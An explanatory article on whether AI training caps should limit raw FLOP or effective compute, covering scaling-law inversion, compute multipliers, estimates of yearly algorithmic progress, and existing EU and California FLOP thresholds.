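# Capping effective compute instead of raw FLOP

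## What a cap on effective compute would limit

A compute cap is a limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The case for a cap is that models trained with more computation are generally more capable, and that computation is easy to count. But developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computation, so under a fixed limit they could train more capable models every year. One remedy is to set the limit in effective compute, which counts those improvements as well as computation. The choice of measure became a practical question for AI companies in late 2026, when the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic each published internal measurements of their models' progress and discussed whether developers could use them to agree on common limits.

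### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust little by little as they process text. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and raw compute is that total with no adjustment for how well the developer used it. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

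*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chips a week, and 10^26 FLOP would take about 530,000. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in practice, so more would be needed.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Pretraining used to take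 nearly all the compute. Its share was 90 to 99% when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to a joint article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

Developers judge pretraining by its loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen before. If the test text has N tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

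loss = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p over all N tokens)

A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1 would have a pretraining loss of zero. One that gave each correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In the second example perplexity is 8, the same as for a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity and pretraining loss are therefore the same quantity.

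Scaling laws are observed relationships between a model's loss and the resources used to train it. As developers increase compute, with parameters and data in proportion, loss falls smoothly but more and more slowly. Each further improvement of a given size requires multiplying the compute, which is why people in this field talk about growth in "times per year". Raw compute predicts loss well but is a rougher guide to what a model can do. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

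### Effective compute and what raises it

A scaling curve holds for one way of training. When the method improves, the whole curve moves, and developers can reach the old level of performance with less compute. Effective compute expresses this movement in FLOP. It is the amount of compute that a fixed reference method would have needed to match a model's measured performance:

E = A × C

Here C is raw compute and A is the compute multiplier. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and the reference method would have needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP to do as well. Then A is 4 and the model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. When the multiplier describes a single improvement, researchers often call it a compute-equivalent gain. Researchers can't measure A directly, so they estimate it by comparing the model with reference models.

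The most familiar way to raise A is with a better algorithm, such as the transformer, which replaced older network designs in language modelling around 2017. Better data also raises A, whether developers filter web text more carefully or use other models to write new training material. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suspects that data explains more of the recent gains than algorithms do, although he is not convinced that the numbers add up.

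Post-training can produce large gains with little compute. The joint article by Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers compares GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI model that had extra training in reasoning and more time to think before answering. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. This is the writers' best guess, because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o.

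Another route is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Epoch AI points out that distillation fits the definition badly. Most of the saving comes from compute already used to train the teacher, and distillation alone does not give a developer a better model than the best one it already has. Finally, a developer can improve results by using more compute when people use the model, letting it reason for longer or giving it tools such as a web browser. C does not include any of this.

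All of these are substitutes for raw compute, and a developer under a raw cap would have good reason to use them. OpenAI made such a substitution even without a cap. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company focused on post-training a smaller model. How many of the substitutes count towards E depends on the measure of performance. Pretraining loss, for instance, does not capture any gains from post-training.

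### A worked example

Suppose a government wants AI to advance no faster than it would if compute doubled each year. It caps the growth of raw compute at 2× a year, expecting an eightfold increase over three years. If efficiency also improves 3× a year, effective compute grows 2 × 3 = 6× a year. Over three years it grows 6 × 6 × 6 = 216×, which is 27 times what the government intended.

If the government caps growth in effective compute at 2× a year while A triples each year, the developer has to cut C, the raw compute it uses for training runs, by a third each year. After three years, it may use 8/27 of the raw compute it started with, or about 30%.

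These rates are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to the one for efficiency:

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute over three years, if raw compute doubles yearly | Raw compute left after three years, if effective compute may only double yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 64× | 100% |
| 3× | 216× | 30% |
| 10× | 8,000× | 0.8% |
| 50× | 1,000,000× | 0.006% |

The last two rows are within the range of serious estimates. Ho's best guess, from February 2026, is that efficiency improves around 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range, 2× to 6× a year, from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate directly from pairs of models with similar capability and got results from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×,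 using a method it describes as quite unreliable. The estimates vary this widely because the data are limited. Companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks go out of date quickly, so many estimates rest on a handful of models, and there is very little public data on post-training.

The older estimates may also be too low now. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation group METR and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs could account for part of that, so the finding does not supply a new value for A, but it makes a rate fitted to the earlier years hard to rely on.

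A may depend on C, although the table treats them as independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this holds at the frontier, a raw cap would slow the growth of A as well as C, and an effective cap would not need to cut raw compute as deeply as the table shows. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the paper extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude.

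Under a raw cap, a regulator knows how much compute a developer may use but not how capable the resulting model will be. An effective cap is meant to remove that uncertainty, but it leads to a dispute over the value of A every time a developer plans a large run.

### Thresholds, ceilings and growth limits

A threshold is a level that triggers duties, such as testing a model or reporting it to a regulator, and a developer that crosses it may keep training if it carries them out. A cap is a level, or a yearly growth rate, that developers may not exceed. Caps need a more accurate measure than thresholds do, because a cap that is somewhat too low blocks a harmless training run, while a threshold with the same error makes a few developers do unnecessary paperwork.

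A cap may be an absolute ceiling, such as 10^27 FLOP for any model, or a limit on growth like the one in the example. Under a fixed ceiling on raw compute, effective compute still rises as fast as A. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites efficiency gains of 3× to 60× a year, concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering a raw limit, and that dangerous models would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. A fixed ceiling on effective compute automatically lowers the raw limit as A rises, because the permitted raw compute is the ceiling divided by A. If A triples each year, the permitted raw compute falls to 1/27 of its starting amount in three years.

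A growth limit is looser than a ceiling. A limit that lets effective compute double every year still allows a thousandfold increase in a decade, so it delays a given capability without ruling it out. People in the debate use "pacing" to mean deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability is built. A ceiling can serve the same purpose if developers agree in advance on when to lift it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes limits of this kind for OpenAI and its competitors, to stay in place until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

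Lifting a cap risks a sudden jump in effective compute, because researchers keep finding efficiency gains that developers cannot fully use while the cap holds. These unused gains are called an algorithmic overhang. In the worked example, a developer whose chip supply had doubled every year could go from 8× to 216× its original effective compute as soon as the cap ended, a jump equal to three years of efficiency gains. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit would still be worth having, but would much prefer one that also restrained the research that creates the overhang.

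### FLOP thresholds now in law

The EU and California both use raw FLOP as a threshold in their AI laws. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This presumption places the model in the Act's systemic risk category, and its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

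Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP is not an offence. The Act lets the Commission change this threshold as technology develops. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, with tens of models about to cross the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

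California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that no current law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A binding cap, in any unit, would be much stronger than SB 53.

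### Four views on what to limit

Heim and Koessler would keep raw FLOP as a first filter and update the threshold, because effective compute is a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Pachocki would set common limits mainly in terms of pretraining loss, which reflects better algorithms and data as well as larger training runs. A limit on benchmark scores would apply to the finished model, so it would also cover post-training. That matters a good deal if GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would instead limit the inputs to research by capping the share of a company's compute that goes into developing new capabilities.

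## How effective compute is calculated from reference models

Effective compute is a relative measure. A developer might report that a model has four times the effective compute of GPT-4 (an example adapted from Heim and Koessler), but the figure means little unless the developer also names the test and training method used for the comparison. Developers usually compare the model's pretraining loss with that of a family of reference models, which researchers train by one method at several sizes. Benchmark scores can replace loss, but loss falls more smoothly as compute rises, so its curve is easier to fit.

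### Inverting a scaling law

The calculation has five steps:

1. Fix a reference recipe, meaning the network design, the training data and all the settings of the training run.
2. Train several models with that recipe, from very small ones up to the largest the budget allows.
3. Measure each model's loss on held-out text, which none of the models saw in training, and fit a curve through the results.
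4. Measure the new model's loss on the same text.
5. Use the curve to find how many FLOP the reference recipe would have needed to reach that loss.

The curve in step 3 usually has this form:

L(C) = L0 + k × C^(−α)

L is loss and C is training compute. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The rest is the reducible loss. The constant k sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it falls as compute grows. With α = 0.05, doubling compute removes only about 3.4% of the reducible loss.

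Step 5 runs the formula backwards:

E = (k / (L_new − L0))^(1/α)

It is easier to see what drives the result by comparing the new model with a reference model that used the same compute. If their reducible losses are R_new and R_ref, then

E = C × (R_ref / R_new)^(1/α)

Everything after C is the compute multiplier, A. Because α is small, 1/α is large, so a small difference in loss becomes a large difference in compute.

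### The calculation with numbers

Suppose that at 10^25 FLOP the reference recipe has a reducible loss of 0.40, with α = 0.05. A new model trained with the same number of FLOP reaches 0.37. The ratio of the two losses is about 1.08, and the exponent 1/α is 20, so effective compute is

E = 10^25 × (0.40/0.37)^20 ≈ 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

An improvement of 7.5% in reducible loss is worth almost five times the compute. Small errors grow in the same way:

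| Change to the example | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8× |
| α is 0.04 | 7.0× |
| α is 0.06 | 3.7× |
| The new model's reducible loss is 0.375 | 3.6× |
| The new model's reducible loss is 0.365 | 6.2× |

An error of 0.005 in the loss matters because the differences between models are also small. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and about 0.156 a year after that. An error of 0.005 therefore equals nearly three months of progress at the older rate and 12 days at the newer one.

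A loss can only be converted into effective compute with a curve fitted to the same text. The curve in the example is therefore unsuitable for OpenAI's figures, where it would turn a fall of 0.156 into a gain of almost 20,000×. Published exponents also differ by more than the table allows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fits an exponent of 0.093 to its own small transformers and cites other studies with values from 0.092 to 0.154. The study with the highest value used different data and a different tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens). The gap between 0.40 and 0.37 would represent a 2.3× gain in effective compute if α were 0.093, but 1.7× if it were 0.154. These are not competing estimates for one model, because the losses would also change on a different text, but they show why a regulator could not take α from someone else's paper.

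The loss floor, L0, is uncertain too. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki lists an "unknown floor" among the challenges for his own proposal. For models close to the reference runs, this uncertainty has little effect on the multiplier once the curve is refitted. If the true floor were 0.05 lower than the researchers thought, both reducible losses would rise by 0.05, to 0.45 and 0.42, and the multiplier would drop to 4.0×. But the researchers would have to refit the curve to the measured losses, which would lower α to about 0.044 and bring the multiplier back up to 4.7×. The floor matters more when the new model is far ahead. For a model with half the reference recipe's reducible loss, the original curve gives about 1,050,000× and the refitted one about 550,000×.

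### What a regulator would have to freeze

AI companies were using effective compute in their safety policies before they had defined it properly. In a forum post, Thomas Larsen points out that OpenAI had said it would run its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, without defining the term. Anthropic defined it and named loss on a test set as a possible measure, but did not specify the baseline techniques or the scale of the comparison. With so much left open, a company could often choose whether a new model counted as passing the trigger. The model in the example passes OpenAI's trigger if α is 0.05 but not if α is 0.154.

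A regulator would therefore have to hold the whole training recipe constant, including how the developer divides compute between model size and training data. Training a standard model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the same 10^25 FLOP could train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Developers used to make their models too large for the amount of data they trained on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that correcting this balance gave a 3.7× efficiency gain for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, with no change to the architecture.

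The choice of recipe can also determine whether there seems to be any progress. One example in the same paper is a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Their multiplier grows by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, a network design from before the transformer, but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer. Both results are correct, because the LSTM makes poorer use of large amounts of compute and so falls further behind as the runs get bigger. Under a growth cap, a regulator that chose the LSTM as its reference would restrict developers for progress that does not appear when the transformer is the reference.

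Developers need to measure loss on the same held-out text, but at present they do not. OpenAI uses text from its own codebase. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can be compared but their heights cannot, because each company uses its own data and units. Some evidence suggests that the kind of text matters less than this implies. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) related the perplexity of open-weight models to their benchmark scores over time, and found much the same results on code, web text and miscellaneous pretraining data. But it tested one trend across many models, and a cap would have to be accurate for a single model.

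Testing every model on the same text would still not make the comparison entirely fair. A model does better on text that resembles its training data, so a developer that trains on a lot of code will have an advantage if the test is a codebase. For this reason Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss to compare models trained on different data sets, and accepted noisier results. This bias is a problem for a cap on loss-based effective compute, which is supposed to count gains from better data.

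Tokenisers cause a simpler problem. Loss is an average per token, so a model that splits the same text into more tokens gets a lower loss. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses are 0.70 and 0.56. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any shared limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the effect. But the correction is easy to miss even within one company. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) passes on a concern that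 OpenAI's own graph may not correct for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. He also notes that OpenAI admits its held-out data set is small.

The regulator would also have to specify how large the compared training runs should be. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes two methods using invented numbers. In the first, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. According to the 2025 scaling curve, the old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the multiplier is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3×. In the second, the company uses the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with only 10^25 FLOP. The old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this model, so the multiplier is 2.5×. The results differ because some improvements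 help more in larger runs.

A cap applies to the model a developer actually builds, so the full-scale comparison is the right way to decide whether the model is over the limit. But this comparison comes too late, after the developer has already done the training. Heim and Koessler count this among the main weaknesses of effective compute, along with unreliable forecasts. A small-scale trial run could give a regulator an estimate in advance, but the estimate will be too low if the new method works best at large scale.

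Finally, everyone has to measure at the same stage of training, which for a loss-based calculation is the end of pretraining.

### Models beyond the reference runs

In the worked example, the new model's effective compute is 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the reference curve has to reach at least that far. Checking the figure directly would require training a model by the obsolete recipe with nearly five times as much compute as the new model used. This would be very expensive and would produce a second model as strong as the one under review, at least as measured by loss. In practice, researchers would extrapolate the curve from smaller runs.

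The accuracy of the result depends on how far researchers extrapolate beyond their largest reference run. Suppose that run used 10^25 FLOP and they estimate the scaling exponent α as 0.045 when it is really 0.05. They get 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 4.8 × 10^25, which is a tolerable error. If their largest run used only 10^23 FLOP, the same mistake gives 9.4 × 10^25, about twice the true value. A developer near the limit would have good reason to dispute the estimate of α.

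Limited data makes long extrapolations less reliable. A bigger run needs more text, and a frozen data set eventually runs out. The researchers then have to repeat text or add lower-quality text, and either choice changes the recipe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* similarly notes that frontier models may have to use lower-quality data as their training sets grow, which would make results from small data sets a poor guide to them.

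Effective compute may also be undefined, because the fitted L0 belongs to the reference recipe and a better design might reach a loss below it. No amount of compute would get the reference recipe to that loss. The numbers stop being useful even before that point. Larsen imagines a regulator that uses LSTMs from 2016 as the reference. If their curve flattens out at large scale, a switch to transformers could look like a millionfold gain in effective compute even though the real difference in capability was small.

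The natural remedy is to replace the reference recipe regularly. In Davidson's example, last year's algorithms serve as the reference for this year's model. Each comparison then covers only one year of progress, and multiplying the yearly results gives a running total, much as statisticians link price indexes. But the errors multiply too. If each of three yearly comparisons is 25% too high, the total is almost twice what it should be. A regulator with a fixed ceiling would have to accept that drift or periodically retrain models with old recipes at a larger scale.

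### Rating a single improvement by ablation

Researchers use the same idea to find out how much one change is worth. In an ablation experiment, they remove or replace one part of the training method and keep the rest the same. They then compare how much compute each version needs to reach a fixed loss. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, write the result as

compute-equivalent gain = C_b / C_e

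where C_b is the compute that the baseline needs and C_e is the compute that the more efficient version needs. If a model reaches the target loss with 10^18 FLOP, and needs 1.5 × 10^18 without a certain improvement, that improvement has a gain of 1.5×.

Published results can sometimes replace an experiment. The best older system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the first transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the transformer gave a compute gain of at least 20×. Comparisons like this are less reliable than ablations because the models usually differ in other ways too. In the same paper, they estimate a gain of about 11× for DeepSeek-V3 over Llama 3.1 405B by comparing the hours of Nvidia chip time used to train each model. But the two developers used different chips and different data, and made many changes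 at once.

Ablations of single components usually find modest gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested changes such as better normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, and newer optimisers, the rules for adjusting parameters during training. Most were worth less than 2×. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicted an improvement of 21.7×, but the researchers measured 7.9× when they made all the changes at once. Sanderson and colleagues got a combined gain of up to 3.5× in their own small models from improvements that should work at any scale.

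The gap between 21.7× and 7.9× shows the risk of giving each technique an official multiplier. A regulator that combined the multipliers for a developer's improvements could overstate their total effect by almost a factor of three. Measuring the complete recipe would be safer.

Tuning is another source of error. Every version of a model needs its own settings, such as how far to move the parameters at each step, and a badly tuned baseline makes the improvement look bigger than it is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a study that found very little difference between Adam and SGD, an older optimiser, for training transformers once SGD had the right settings. Researchers had long believed SGD was much worse. The paper says its own LSTM results could have the same problem, because few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs. A frozen reference recipe would have this weakness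 too, since almost nobody would still be working to improve it.

Patel and Han extended the method from single components to whole years of progress. They took an openly published training recipe and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. At that scale, newer data was worth a 12.0× increase in compute and newer recipes a 3.7× increase. Their result supports Anson Ho's suspicion that data has recently contributed more than algorithms. However, 10^19 FLOP is a millionth of the EU's threshold, and frontier developers do not publish their data or recipes.

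### Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress

A regulator enforcing a cap on effective compute would measure each new model, so it would not need to assume a yearly rate of progress. The rate does matter for deciding where to set the cap and for lowering a raw FLOP limit on a schedule.

For the period up to 2023, the main estimate is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They did not retrain old models. They collected published losses on three standard test sets, added 25 evaluations of their own, and ended up with about 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted a scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data:

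L = L0 + a/N^x + b/D^y

Here N and D are the effective numbers of parameters and training tokens. They equal the real numbers in a base year, and then each grows by a constant percentage a year on top of any real increase. The fit gives the extra growth rates needed to explain why later models did better than their size and data alone would predict. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute from better algorithms.

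Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). They tried around 90 versions of the model, and the ten best gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Their preferred version leaves out L0 because they could not estimate it well from their data, but including it made little difference to the halving time.

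The paper is also the source of the much-quoted estimate that algorithms improved efficiency 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and say their data do not directly show even a 10,000× gain. They could not distinguish better data from better use of data. Newer models also tended to be larger, so the effects of algorithms and scale were hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 analysis in which Whitfill argues that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

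That paper's own experiments give a lower estimate than 22,000×. Extrapolating from small models to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was on trend for notable models in 2023 but well below the largest runs, gives a total gain of 3,360× since 2012, or about 2.1× a year. The paper suggests that better data, better tokenisers and many small improvements might explain the difference, or that its measured exponents might be slightly off. Patel and Han's results for very small models imply a similar rate from 2019 to 2025, about 44× over six years or 1.9× a year, if their gains from data and recipes can be multiplied.

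*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which has fallen by 5× to 10× a year for frontier models. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, the paper looks only at open models, where competition should keep prices close to costs, and removes the part of the decline that comes from cheaper hardware. That leaves about 3× a year. But these are the costs of running a model, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

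Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate of algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, notes that his guess is close to the estimates from Ho and colleagues and from *The Price of Progress*. As halving times, the three figures are 6, 8 and 7½ months respectively. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Ho and colleagues measured training loss on old test sets, *The Price of Progress* measured the price of running models, and Amodei gave only a guess. Still, Epoch AI's literature review from the same month also put progress in pretraining at several times a year.

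Estimates are much higher when they measure how little compute is now needed to match an older model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a range of scores on a combined benchmark index. For each score, it tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it and fits a line to the decline. A subjectively weighted average of those lines gives about 60× a year, which means that the compute required halves every two months. In a discussion of the paper, its author preferred the median to the average because outliers affect it less, and noted that the rate was 16× to 26× at some capability levels. The index tests finished models, so these figures include gains from post-training and from learning from stronger models, which the loss-based estimates leave out.

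| Estimate | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law fitted to the published losses of 231 models | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small experiments, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Old and new recipes and data sets, retrained at small scale | About 1.9×, if the gains multiply |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices for running open models, adjusted for hardware | 3× |
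| MIRI | Least training compute to reach each benchmark level | About 60×, with some levels at 16× to 26× |

AI companies have better data than any of these researchers, and efficiency inside those companies is rumoured to improve 10× a year. Davidson guesses that such figures come from comparing each new model at full size with the previous year's scaling curve. If so, they are closer than the public estimates to what a cap on effective compute would measure, but outsiders cannot check them without the curves.

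## The case for keeping raw FLOP and adjusting the number

A regulator that counts raw FLOP needs no scaling curve, reference models or held-out text. Supporters of raw compute accept that efficiency gains make any fixed limit less effective over time, but they would rather change the number occasionally than adopt a unit that developers can argue about. Their case is strong for thresholds but much weaker for caps, especially since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 how little compute most of its recent models had used.

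### Counting FLOP before a run starts

A developer can work out the size of a planned training run from its hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × rated speed × running time × share of rated speed achieved

A training run on 20,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, lasting 100 days at 40% of that speed, uses about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The 6 × N × D rule gives a second count, which is 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 3 × 10^13 training tokens. The developer has to plan all of this before training starts, so a regulator can ask for the figures in advance and compare the two counts.

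An error in the inputs to a raw FLOP estimate changes the total only in proportion. If the chips reach 44% of their rated speed instead of 40%, the total rises by 10%. Converting pretraining loss to effective compute, by contrast, makes any error in the loss many times larger.

Heim and Koessler add that cloud providers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small companies. Transformer's late-2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* uses this point against critics who would test models directly for dangerous capabilities. Without some filter, every new model would need expensive tests, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Other simple filters, such as the number of users, can't be measured until after release, which is too late.

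Raw compute still needs counting rules. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for counting it, but think the details matter little while training compute is growing about 4× a year. They would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. A recital in the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The choice matters more now that developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

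Even the FLOP is not a perfectly fixed unit, because chips can perform more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, says that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with an 8-bit format as with a 16-bit one, while older chips are usually twice as fast. The same chips running for the same time could produce very different FLOP totals depending on the format. But a regulator could settle such questions with a single written rule, and it could not do that for the compute multiplier.

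### Heim and Koessler's objection to effective compute

Effective compute tracks risk better than raw compute does, but Heim and Koessler want a first filter that regulators can measure easily and early.

Effective compute would also remain a proxy. In their account, raw compute is a crude guide to a model's capabilities and an even cruder guide to its risks. Adjusting for efficiency gives a better estimate of capabilities but does little to improve the estimate of risk, because the danger from a given capability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack, which scaling curves don't measure.

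Heim and Koessler would therefore leave the precise work to a second stage, in which developers of models above the threshold would run capability evaluations. The results would help determine which safeguards they needed.

A cap has no later step to correct for a rough measure. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model needs, and that developers should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. A binding cap on raw FLOP goes well beyond what they defend.

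### Lowering the limit on a schedule

The simplest way to allow for efficiency gains is to write them into the rule. If g is the expected gain per year, then

limit after t years = starting limit / g^t

This amounts to a cap on effective compute with one assumed multiplier for the whole industry. It avoids measuring individual models but requires choosing g, and published estimates of g vary widely. The table shows how long a tenfold cut, such as from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, would take to lose its effect.

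| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Time until a tenfold cut is used up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | Patel and Han, small models, pretraining only | 3.6 years |
| 2.7× | Ho and colleagues, published losses to 2023 | 2.3 years |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess, including post-training | 1 year |
| 60× | MIRI, least compute to match an older model | 7 months |

An error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress compounds each year. Suppose a regulator assumes 3× a year. If the true rate is 10×, the limit after three years allows 37 times as much effective compute as intended. If the true rate is 2×, the limit allows only 30% of the intended amount.

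A schedule also treats all developers as equally efficient. Under the same raw limit, a company with a multiplier of 8 can train a model with four times as much effective compute as a company with a multiplier of 2 can. The cap is therefore loosest for the developers best able to advance the frontier. These developers would also have a reason to keep their methods secret, because the regulator would cut the limit faster if it knew how quickly they were improving.

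### Letting a regulator revise the limit

A regulator could instead revise the number as evidence comes in. In the EU, the Commission would do this through delegated acts, which are rules that a law empowers it to adopt. The regulator then does not have to commit years in advance to a guess about g. But companies can lobby over each revision, and the regulator can put it off.

Regulators can raise a FLOP threshold as well as lower it. Heim and Koessler accept efficiency gains as a reason to lower a threshold, but if regulators learn that models just above it pose little risk, they should raise it. Cheaper computing also brings more small developers above a fixed threshold, which makes the rules more burdensome and oversight more costly. Transformer leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall in the long term, although it slowly rises in the version Transformer describes as light-touch.

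These reasons apply to a filter meant to direct limited attention to the riskiest models. If a cap is meant to limit capability, the burden of oversight is a poor reason to allow larger training runs.

### Tying the limit to the largest run

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models different thresholds would cover. They assumed the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1× a year and developers would use 30 to 40% of it to train models for release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

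| Threshold | Public models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028, median and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 (45 to 148) |

The number of new models above each fixed threshold rises every year. Kumar and Manning compared this with a frontier-linked threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. That threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

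The median stays steady partly because the forecast assumes that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models in much the same way. The database also omits many lesser-known models, so the counts for fixed thresholds may be too low. The totals also don't predict how many models the EU would regulate, because some will never reach the European market and companies that modify existing models could add to the number.

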